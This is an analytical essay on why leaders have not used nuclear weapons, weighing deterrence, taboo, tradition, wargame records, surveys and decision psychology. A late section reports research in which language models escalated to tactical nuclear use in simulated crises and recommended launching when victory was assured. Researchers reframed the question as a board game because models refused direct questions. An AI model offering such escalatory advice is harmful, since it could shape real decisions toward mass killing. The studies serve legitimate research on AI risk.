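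Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons are the most useful test, because deterrence should be weakest there. Neither the Soviet Union, which left Afghanistan in defeat, nor Britain, which fought Argentina over the Falklands in 1982, used nuclear weapons, and fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy cannot explain either case. But deterrence can still matter in such wars. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but they had Soviet backing, so an American president had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond. Practicality alone could also explain Soviet restraint in Afghanistan, because guerrillas in the mountains are poor targets for a nuclear weapon.

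Leaders may have other reasons for restraint even when the enemy has no powerful friends. Costlow (2023), in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, lists seven reasons why a leader might spare an enemy without nuclear weapons. Other states might join the war, allies might withdraw their support, and hostile states might build nuclear weapons of their own. The attack might look like a sign of weakness, be out of proportion to what was at stake in the war, or lose support at home. People might also think it immoral, though Costlow doubts that this would matter much in Russia or China. He gives six more reasons for restraint against a nuclear-armed enemy, including uncontrolled escalation and the chance that missile defences would stop the attack. He also mentions leaders who care how history will see them, but he expects them to hold back because resorting to the bomb would look weak, which is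 a different motive from feeling responsible for the dead. His lists are possibilities rather than findings, but they show how many other causes one would have to rule out before crediting a leader's restraint to responsibility.

### A convention, a taboo or a tradition

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked on nuclear strategy since the 1950s, asked in his 2005 Nobel lecture why nuclear weapons had gone unused for sixty years. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed. Schelling thought this prediction had failed largely because of the taboo that Dulles had complained about in 1953. He described the taboo as a convention, in which nuclear weapons are different because everyone treats them as different. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the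 largest conventional bombs, yet governments still treated even the smallest as different from conventional weapons.

Schelling compared the limit on using nuclear weapons to other limits that armies either respect completely or abandon. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China during the Korean War. Such limits hold because there is no obvious place to stop after crossing them. Using one small nuclear weapon makes it harder to object to using a second or a larger one, which gives a government a reason to avoid even a use that would kill few people.

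Schelling also thought that the convention grew stronger with age. He took Johnson's 1964 remark about "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use to mean that the nuclear states had built up an investment they would lose by using the weapons. His best evidence was that he had never come across any public discussion of whether Moscow might use the bomb to escape a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan. He also noted that in the 1960s the Soviet Union officially held that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet spent heavily on aircraft to carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war.

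But Schelling thought the convention could be broken. He was confident that if Iraq had used chemical weapons with devastating effect in 1991, and the president had thought it essential to escalate, the military would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons. He also admitted that nobody knows whether the convention would have recovered if Truman or Nixon had broken it. One use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, but it might also have shown that the weapons worked.

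In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald calls deterrence, the usual explanation, "either wrong or incomplete" and argues that a moral prohibition restrained American leaders. Such a prohibition can restrain leaders because they come to believe that nuclear use is wrong, or because they expect the public to reject it as wrong. The leader's own conscience matters only in the first case. On Korea, Tannenwald emphasises Eisenhower's concern about opinion at home and abroad, which mostly fits the second.

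The Korean records are hard to reconcile with her account. Eisenhower's council discussed nuclear weapons in terms of targets and cost, which is not usually how people discuss something they consider unthinkable. The political scientist Harald Müller insists that a taboo allows no exceptions, and by that standard there was no nuclear taboo in 1953. A defender can reply that the taboo was still forming, which is reasonable, since Eisenhower and Dulles would not have wanted to remove a prohibition that had no force. But if so, the taboo cannot be the main reason for restraint in Korea, one of the hardest cases for any explanation to cover.

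T. V. Paul, in his 2009 book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, takes a position between deterrence and taboo. He thinks that leaders follow a tradition of non-use largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent. A tradition is weaker than a taboo because a leader can consider breaking it, weigh the consequences, and decide in a desperate enough war to accept them. Paul's account fits the American record better than Tannenwald's because it explains why presidents kept discussing nuclear use and kept the option open, but did not take it.

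A tradition of non-use can also produce a sense of responsibility. Johnson, unlike Truman in 1945, had a record of non-use to break, and he called using the weapons "a political decision of the highest order". Some of the burden that later presidents felt may therefore have come from that record. If so, responsibility and tradition are not fully separate causes, and a single nuclear attack by any state might weaken both.

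More accurate weapons could make it easier to tell whether the nuclear taboo or a sense of responsibility restrains a leader. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with existing land-based missiles would kill three to four million people, and that low-yield precision weapons might reduce the number to as few as 700. A leader who follows the taboo should refuse both strikes, but one who holds back because he could not answer for millions of deaths would lose most of his reason to refuse the low-yield strike. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, said in a 2017 interview that precision could make the weapons more usable.

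### Officials in wargames

Most of the evidence so far is about what leaders did in a handful of crises. Pauly looked for more cases in the records of 26 political-military wargames played by senior American officials and officers between 1958 and 1972. Teams acted as governments in an invented crisis, sometimes against nuclear-armed opponents and sometimes against opponents without nuclear weapons. Afterwards the players discussed why they had acted as they did, and note-takers recorded the discussion. Censors cared more about the real weapons data in the files than about the players' arguments, so the arguments are often easier to get than the minutes of a real crisis.

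The players were also the right people to study. Surveys sample the public, which does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a point made in the notice for Pauly's Harvard seminar (Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*). Some players, including McGeorge Bundy, advised presidents in real crises. During the Cuban crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games that Schelling designed, said that events showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

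Players almost always decided against using nuclear weapons. To find out why, Pauly searched the game records for talk of deterrence, practicality and other reasons. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019), players referred to deterrence in twelve games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight and precedent in one. For ethics, Ludvik gives a figure of two games in one place and three in another.

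Ludvik, a political scientist at Charles University in Prague, admires the study but objects, among other things, that its counts cannot show which reasons were enough by themselves. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one, a 1964 game about Vietnam called Sigma I. Reputation, precedent and ethics always appeared alongside other reasons, so they might have made no difference on their own.

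He also wants more detail about the scenarios, because the study's appendix describes the first game only as a "Poland crisis". If NATO and Soviet armies were fighting in Poland, the players' restraint needs explaining. If the Soviet Union was putting down a revolt there, as it did in Hungary in 1956, NATO would probably have stood aside and nobody would have expected the use of nuclear weapons. The number of games without nuclear use could therefore overstate how much temptation the players resisted.

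Ludvik's third complaint is that about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable. In a game called Epsilon 72, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and nobody would promise that a nuclear war would stay limited or achieve anything worthwhile. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though the first reason is about practicality. In another game, Detex, the players could not see how small nuclear weapons would deter further attacks, even though the designers had tried to make them attractive and safe to use. Pauly coded that game as ambiguous. Recoding these two games could raise practicality from nine games to eleven, almost level with deterrence. The order of the leading reasons is therefore uncertain, but no plausible recoding of these two games would make ethics one of them.

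Ludvik puts too much weight on silence in concluding that few policymakers can have shared the taboo, or they would have talked about it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute working mainly for the US Air Force, ran in the 1950s. Many of the people there had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few of them treated nuclear war lightly. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games, while the social scientists held back without using much moral language to explain why. The officials Pauly studied may also have held back for moral reasons without saying so. A colonel who dreads killing a hundred thousand people can tell other colonels that conventional bombs would do the job. The minutes of Eisenhower's council have the same weakness as evidence, since they record only what people said.

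The games weaken the claim about responsibility mainly because players held back even though they knew nobody would die from their decisions. They carried little of the burden that Bundy thought sobered presidents. Fear of retaliation, doubts about military value and worry about reputation seem to have been enough to restrain these experienced officials. If so, a sense of responsibility is not needed to explain why presidents held back in similar situations, though it may have added to their caution.

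Good players in a crisis game may imagine the burden of real responsibility. Schelling recalled that participants came to see the crisis as real or possible. But imagination can make people bolder as well as more careful, and players who know that colleagues are watching may want to look prudent.

Not every game ended in restraint. In 1983, after the period that Pauly studied, the defense secretary took part in a game in which limited nuclear use got out of control. *Nuclear war games*, a 2024 Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the game, argues that this was to be expected because a conventional war that turns nuclear has no natural stopping point. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article, suggests that nuclear use happens in scenarios but not in practice because the people who write the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing the line. A designer can make nuclear use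 more likely by choosing what the players have to worry about, so a low rate of use in one set of games is not an estimate of the rate in real wars.

The lessons of the games also did not necessarily reach the person with the authority. In Sigma II, another Vietnam game of 1964, the teams ruled out a nuclear attack and then ended up in a war that the United States could not win. Pauly told the Harvard Political Review that Johnson made little use of the National Security Council's staff and preferred to talk things over at lunch with a few trusted advisers.

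### Is concern for reputation a kind of responsibility?

In eight of Pauly's games, participants talked about reputation, including the worry that the United States would look like a warmonger. Concern for reputation is the hardest of the rival causes to separate from a sense of responsibility, because part of feeling responsible is believing that one must answer for the result, usually to others such as voters, allies or historians. Khrushchev's remark to Castro that survivors would have blamed the leaders is about both reputation and responsibility.

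If a leader could use a nuclear weapon and be sure that everyone would blame another country, concern for reputation would give no reason to hold back. A sense of responsibility still could, because the leader would know that they had caused the deaths. In 2017, according to one unconfirmed report, Trump discussed using a nuclear weapon and blaming another country.

The fear of looking like warmongers is mostly about the country's standing, which affects its alliances and influence. An official can worry about that without feeling personal guilt, as a company lawyer worries about a lawsuit. Most of the talk about reputation in the games therefore probably reflected a motive other than responsibility. Fear of blame does reflect responsibility when a leader thinks he would deserve the blame. Kennedy came close to this when he worried about how the record would look if war came after he had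 turned down the missile trade.

The difference matters in practice because reputation restrains a leader only as long as the audience disapproves. American officials have long assumed that it would disapprove. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper in which officials expected Americans to support their government in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but expected many more people in Western Europe to doubt that the war was just.

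Schwartz tested this assumption with survey experiments in the United States and India, varying which country was considering a nuclear attack. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a strike on a terrorist group's underground weapons laboratory. Respondents supported an attack by an allied or partner country as much as one by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent approved, even when a foreign country was attacking, according to his summary for Lawfare. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear escalation, and real photographs of a destroyed city could change minds quickly. A leader's reputation also depends on foreign governments as well as foreign voters. Still, the results suggest that some leaders may have been held back by fear of a stronger outcry than they would have faced. If a future leader learns this from polls, that restraint could disappear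 without any change in character.

### What the public would accept

American voters are also less opposed to nuclear use than the taboo would imply. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told respondents that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the expected number of civilian deaths was the same. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when both had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional attack's chance fell to 45 per cent.

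People who followed a taboo would not have changed their minds so easily. Press and colleagues conclude that the public weighs the military advantage and has only a weak aversion to the weapons themselves. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies. Oddly, officials mentioned this objection in just one of Pauly's 26 games.

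Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a harsher test in 2017, modelled on the choice Truman faced. Respondents imagined a ground war in Iran in which 20,000 American soldiers would die in a final march on the capital. The alternative was to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear attack on a city. The attack killed 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the attack even if it killed two million.

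Many of these people presumably thought they were being responsible, since they were saving American soldiers. Truman had defended Hiroshima with the same argument, and the fourth condition fails here too. Later surveys with the legal scholar Janina Dill extended to Britain, France and Israel, where people also supported nuclear use more when it worked better than conventional weapons and less as civilian deaths rose.

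Other researchers get different answers by changing the question. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians do restrain American opinion. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area. This is better evidence of a taboo than anything in the American surveys, because nobody would have died in such an explosion. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that most of these experiments use invented scenarios without real political stakes, and built their own around what Trump had said about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

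Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers. Someone who approves of killing two million people in a survey will never have to give the order, explain it or live with it. If responsibility restrains leaders, respondents should therefore be more willing to approve of such killing than a president would be. Officials are more cautious than members of the public, at least in games. Pauly found that the officials in his sample were much more careful than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

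That comparison partly supports Bundy's idea that experience of government sobers people. No lives were at stake in either group's games, so the weight of a real decision cannot explain the difference between the groups. The officials may have known more about what the weapons do, been older, or had careers in which rash people do not get far. They may also have brought a habit of responsibility from their jobs. The claim depends on this last possibility, but the comparison does not separate it from the others.

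### What happens when players think they can disarm the enemy

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had an advantage over Pauly because they ran the same game repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. In all, 580 people played in 115 teams, mostly in the United States but also in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Some were students, but more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

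Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had an exploit, a secret way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. Another learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, which the researchers called a vulnerability. A third had both, and the fourth had neither. The descriptions of the two were almost identical. In each case the attack would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

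No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but 9 per cent did in the second. The rate was 21 per cent among teams with only an exploit, 11 per cent among teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, and zero among teams without an exploit. Although these percentages represent only about ten teams, and the researchers deliberately gave the players a stronger cyber weapon than any country is likely to have, the results clearly link having an exploit to nuclear use.

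This is also what one would expect if fear of retaliation explained much of the restraint. An exploit makes retaliation less likely, but it does not change who gave the order or how many people the attack would kill on the other side. A player held back by a taboo, or by being unable to bear causing those deaths, should therefore have ignored the exploit, but some teams did not. A player with an exploit could perhaps argue that striking first would save lives at home, but then the sense of responsibility was a reason to attack.

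Schneider and colleagues read the low overall rate of nuclear use as evidence that the nuclear taboo is still strong. Some of their players' comments support this, such as the remark that firing nuclear weapons was "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Others wanted to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths", which could reflect conscience or fear of retaliation. The best evidence for the taboo is that 79 per cent of exploit-only teams still did not use nuclear weapons. But these teams may also have feared retaliation, because their cyber attack was likely but not certain to work, which left a real chance of a nuclear reply.

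The players' confidence is the more worrying result. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used the cyber weapon, as did 92 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Around 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned attacks to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 relied on the cyber weapon. Many players thought it was a mild option because it was secret, but attacking a rival's nuclear command during an invasion could easily look like the start of a nuclear strike. These players probably did not feel reckless. The first condition is recognising that the act could be catastrophic, and they failed it because they trusted a tool they had reason to doubt.

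Learning that they were vulnerable mostly made players more careful, contrary to the common fear that a vulnerable government would strike before it lost control of its weapons. In teams that had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it encouraged nuclear restraint. But some teams protected themselves by pre-delegating launch authority or handing it to an automatic system. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Eisenhower had turned to a similar solution in the 1950s.

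Restraint also depended on who was playing. In an earlier series of cyber wargames, players were generally cautious, and restraint failed in only one game, because a team leader was unusually willing to take risks. That leader began with cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and then launched a large conventional offensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*. One such leader in a series is enough to break the fifth condition. In Schneider's games, the group sometimes restrained the leader. A player acting as head of government reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons, but the advisers in a real American launch conference have no power to overrule or impeach the president. Language models have also shown escalatory tendencies in simulated nuclear wargames, according to Rautenbach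 in *Play to prevent*.

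## How pressure, advisers and machines affect responsibility

A leader can feel fully responsible for a decision and still judge it badly. In a nuclear crisis, the leader has to estimate what the enemy intends, whether a strike would work and what would follow, usually in a hurry and from other people's summaries. The leader can also pass part of the decision to advisers or a machine, and then feel less responsible for the result. Psychologists have studied both problems, though mostly with volunteers playing for small sums.

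### Four biases and a leader's advisers

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes four biases that she thinks make nuclear decisions worse. One is overconfidence, or being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. In wargame experiments she helped run, overconfident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win. Another is the planning fallacy, or expecting a project to go faster and cost less than it will. Her example is Vladimir Putin, who thought he could win in Ukraine in three days. A third is the illusion of validity, or trusting a prediction because the story behind it is coherent. The psychologist Scott Plous found that people rated a nuclear war after a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible because the second possibility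 includes the first.

The prominence effect is the strongest objection to the claim that a sense of responsibility restrains leaders. People who have to justify a choice tend to fall back on the value that is easiest to defend, and for a head of government that is the safety of their own citizens. Harm to foreigners then counts for little, however great it is. McDermott attributes the effect to the need to justify one's actions to oneself and to others, which is very close to believing that one must answer for them. A leader who feels more answerable may therefore be more willing to use the justification that permits the most violence. Truman's remark that American soldiers were worth a couple of Japanese cities fits this well.

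McDermott expects all four biases to be worst where power rests with one person rather than institutions. Leaders with that kind of power choose advisers for loyalty, so the people who understand a new weapon may be absent or afraid to speak. But elected leaders also shut out objectors. In 1980 Jimmy Carter grew tired of hearing his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, oppose a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and he held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. Carter did this even though few presidents took nuclear command as seriously as he did.

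Time pressure makes it harder to correct a first impression. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), new hypersonic glide weapons can steer around sensors, which could leave a president even less time to decide. Leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In 1962, Kennedy needed several days to give up the idea of an air strike.

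A leader's own emotions can also make a crisis less predictable. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) examines Schelling's idea that a government can pressure an enemy with a threat that leaves something to chance. People usually take "chance" to mean accidents and disobedient officers. Pauly and McDermott point out that in most crises someone still chooses whether to escalate, and that two governments calculating coolly would never choose a nuclear exchange. Some of the danger must therefore come from leaders who lose control of themselves. If the second condition, that the decision is the leader's, includes self-control, it is harder to meet than it looks.

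As a remedy, McDermott proposes checklists like those hospitals use to make sure staff wash their hands. Before authorising a launch, a leader would have to answer set questions, such as which values matter most. This would cost little, but she admits that the leaders who most need such a procedure are the least likely to adopt it. A president facing incoming missiles may also not have time to complete a checklist. Her evidence comes mostly from experiments on ordinary people, along with examples of leaders who went wrong. It shows that leaders can make these errors, but not how often they do so with nuclear weapons at stake. Kennedy and Khrushchev made several of them during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 but still stopped short of war.

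### Deciding for other people

Bundy thought that the burden of nuclear decisions sobered presidents. Experimenters can test a small version of this idea by asking people to choose for others. In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions*, Edelson, Polania and colleagues (2018) put volunteers in charge of groups and let them either make each decision or leave it to the group. The volunteers left more decisions to the group when the outcome affected everyone than when it affected only themselves, which the researchers call responsibility aversion. According to the University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow*, people wanted to be more certain before they decided for others, and differences in their fear of losses, appetite for risk or love of control did not explain the aversion.

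Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, then removed risk from the task. Volunteers looked at two circles, in most versions for 0.7 seconds, and said which held more dots, sometimes for their own payoff and sometimes for a group of four that included them. They were equally accurate either way but less confident when deciding for the group. The effect was small. In the statistical model of confidence, the coefficient for deciding for the group was −0.05 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to −0.03), compared with 0.41 for the difference in dots. The effect persisted among 108 people who were told after each answer whether they had been right. Quadrupling the reward for a volunteer playing alone did not lower confidence, so the presence of other people seems to matter more than the size of the reward.

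In another version, volunteers could hand the choice to a panel of experts. They did so more often when the group's payoff was at stake if the experts were right 90 per cent of the time, but responsibility for the group made no clear difference if the experts were right only 70 per cent of the time.

These results support Bundy up to a point. A president who doubts his own judgement and wants more evidence is probably safer with the launch codes. But responsibility did not make the volunteers more accurate, and their extra doubt made them lean on whoever seemed reliable. A president could lean on an adviser urging patience or on a general as sure of himself as Curtis LeMay.

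The Zurich research also gives a reason to doubt that presidents react as ordinary volunteers do. People with little responsibility aversion are more willing to lead. Someone who has spent decades seeking the highest office is therefore likely to be less averse to responsibility than most people, and may feel its burden less.

Deciding for others does not reliably make people more cautious. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. People took less risk for others in medical choices and more in choices about personal relationships. With money, they took more risk for others over possible gains and less over possible losses. Another meta-analysis, *Decision making for others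 involving risk* (2020), examined the same question because earlier studies had conflicted. Across the two reviews, the average difference is very small or absent.

The findings on losses are the most relevant, since leaders in a crisis usually choose among bad outcomes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found that people facing losses gambled less for a friend than for themselves, and less still for a stranger. This would favour restraint if leaders could tell which choice was the gamble, but outside an experiment no one can label an option as safe. Kennedy and LeMay disagreed about which option was the gamble during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

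In *Self-other differences in decision making under risk*, people deciding for others preferred sure gains, apparently because others could blame them for a bad result. Batteux and colleagues found the opposite for financial gains, so even the direction of the effect is still unsettled.

All these stakes are tiny compared with those of a war. In the dot experiments, the volunteers played for points, shared the outcome with the people they decided for, and harmed nobody. Their confidence tended to fall most when they felt closest to their group. A nuclear strike would mostly kill people outside the leader's own group, so the results are better evidence of a leader's caution with citizens' lives than of any reluctance to kill foreigners.

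### Passing the decision to a machine

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned that people admire machines partly because handing a terrible decision to a machine lets them escape blame. Someone who dreads responsibility can shift it to chance, to superiors whose policies he cannot challenge, or to a device that he does not fully understand but believes to be objective. Wiener compared this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that each man can think he did not kill. He expected the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

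A leader who dreads a decision may want someone or something else to make it, whereas people who rely on a leader's sense of responsibility assume that the leader will refuse. The Zurich volunteers did this on a small scale, delegating more when others depended on them and the experts seemed accurate. Sharing a decision can also reduce guilt, and in experiments with dishonest messages people behaved worse when a partner took an active part. The proposals to require a second official's consent for first use could have this effect, but the harm is probably smaller than the benefit, because the second official can also refuse.

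Most nuclear governments have promised to keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed it, although talks on nuclear arms had stalled. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven nuclear-armed states that have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea.

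AI Frontiers argues that the two leaders made this promise easily because neither would ever have considered giving the launch decision to a machine. Leaders at that level rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share power. The argument is convincing about formal authority, but a leader can keep that authority and still depend on a machine for the facts.

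Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, is more worried about that dependence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He knows of no evidence that any state intends to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But software that sorts images or drafts intelligence summaries elsewhere in the military can influence what a president believes, perhaps without the president knowing. People also tend to trust machines too much when time is short and the facts are unclear, a habit called automation bias. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. The non-binding Biden-Xi statement covers none of this. A 2022 working paper by France, Britain and the United States went further, promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, though it did not mention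 AI.

A president who acts on a false assessment may feel fully responsible for the decision and still fail the first condition, which is to recognise what the act will do. In 1979, NORAD officers caught a false alarm by checking separate instruments. If the same software has shaped several of the reports a president receives, their agreement will look like confirmation but won't be a real check.

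### Language models in nuclear games

Armed forces and defence ministries have begun to use large language models, so researchers have tested what these models choose in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, including a test of an alliance, a struggle for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

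At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Since Payne's totals for all-out war include these accidents, some of the tactical uses may not have been deliberate either.

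Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one final turn it described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war. Presidents who asked for smaller options hoped for the same kind of limit.

Payne offers two main explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. One is that they lack fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and the nuclear taboo may rest partly on people's horror at images of Hiroshima. The other is that humans have never faced enough pressure to show how strong their taboo is. He also suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable. His games cannot show which of these explanations hold, because he did not vary fear,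 history or training.

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use with a different design. Eight models answered single multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios in which real states were the decision-makers. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but chose actual use in less than 2 per cent. The combined rate for threats and use was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the two countries' real policies.

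The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not notice this inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so nobody knows whether human experts would have been more consistent.

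Also in August, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario without deterrence. The models advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest, when launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in nearly every condition, even when their side was already winning. In that winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of the English runs and 13 per cent of the Japanese ones. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

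Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80 per cent of its Japanese answers from the winning position and in 43 per cent of its English ones, although the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Among the English answers, it launched in one of the 13 with moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 without it. This complicates Payne's point about fear, because Sonnet presumably felt no more horror in Japanese than in English. Its training on human writing may therefore produce restraint without any feeling behind it. But that restraint disappeared in most runs when the instructions called for English. McDermott argues that AI "has no conscience", and these results suggest that a leader should not expect a model to supply one reliably.

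All three studies tested GPT-5.2. The model used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, almost never in the multiple-choice questions, and almost always when Touchent's rules made launching a sure win. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The rates therefore depend heavily on test design, and none of them predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis. The companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

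Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data on language models but very little on how people would run a crisis. Human players bring experience, habits and fears to a wargame, and can explain their choices afterwards. Panda and Reddie also find the models' aggression unsurprising, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, whose records seldom reach the training data.

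They are right that Payne's 95 per cent is no evidence of what a president would do, and the senior officials in Pauly's wargames almost never chose nuclear weapons. But their objection does not answer Shanahan's concern. A staff officer who asks a model for options may pass on a nuclear threat it suggested to a leader who does not know where the suggestion came from. The leader's sense of responsibility will then apply to a choice that the model helped to frame.

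### The dispute over the Minab school

The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 has shown how hard it can be to assign blame when software helps to select targets. The weapons were conventional, but American forces used AI to track and sort targets. They struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers. In November 2026 Newsweek reported, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed it on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

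Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

All these statements could be true. A program that works correctly will still pick the wrong building if its records are out of date, and an officer can approve a target without having had time to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests that each target may have received little attention.

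Outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed to the deaths until the Pentagon publishes its findings, but the dispute does show how many things can be blamed. An officer who can blame an old database, a vendor's program and a model inside it has less reason to believe beforehand that he will be responsible for the deaths, and that belief is supposed to restrain him. A president who ordered a nuclear strike would find it harder to shift the blame, because he alone has the authority to order one, but he could still blame the system that indicated an attack was coming.

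## How much eighty years without nuclear use can prove

Eighty years without nuclear use is weaker evidence than it sounds that leaders will hold back. Only the crises in which use was possible tested their restraint, and there have been few of them.

### What an unbroken record rules out

Suppose there have been ten such crises, each with the same chance of nuclear use, and that none of them affected the others. If that chance was 26 per cent, each crisis had a 74 per cent chance of ending without use. The chance that all ten would end that way is 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent. If the risk per crisis was higher, that outcome was even less likely. Statisticians usually set the cutoff at 5 per cent, so they call 26 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk. For n crises, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

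| Crises without nuclear use | Upper bound on the chance of use per crisis |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

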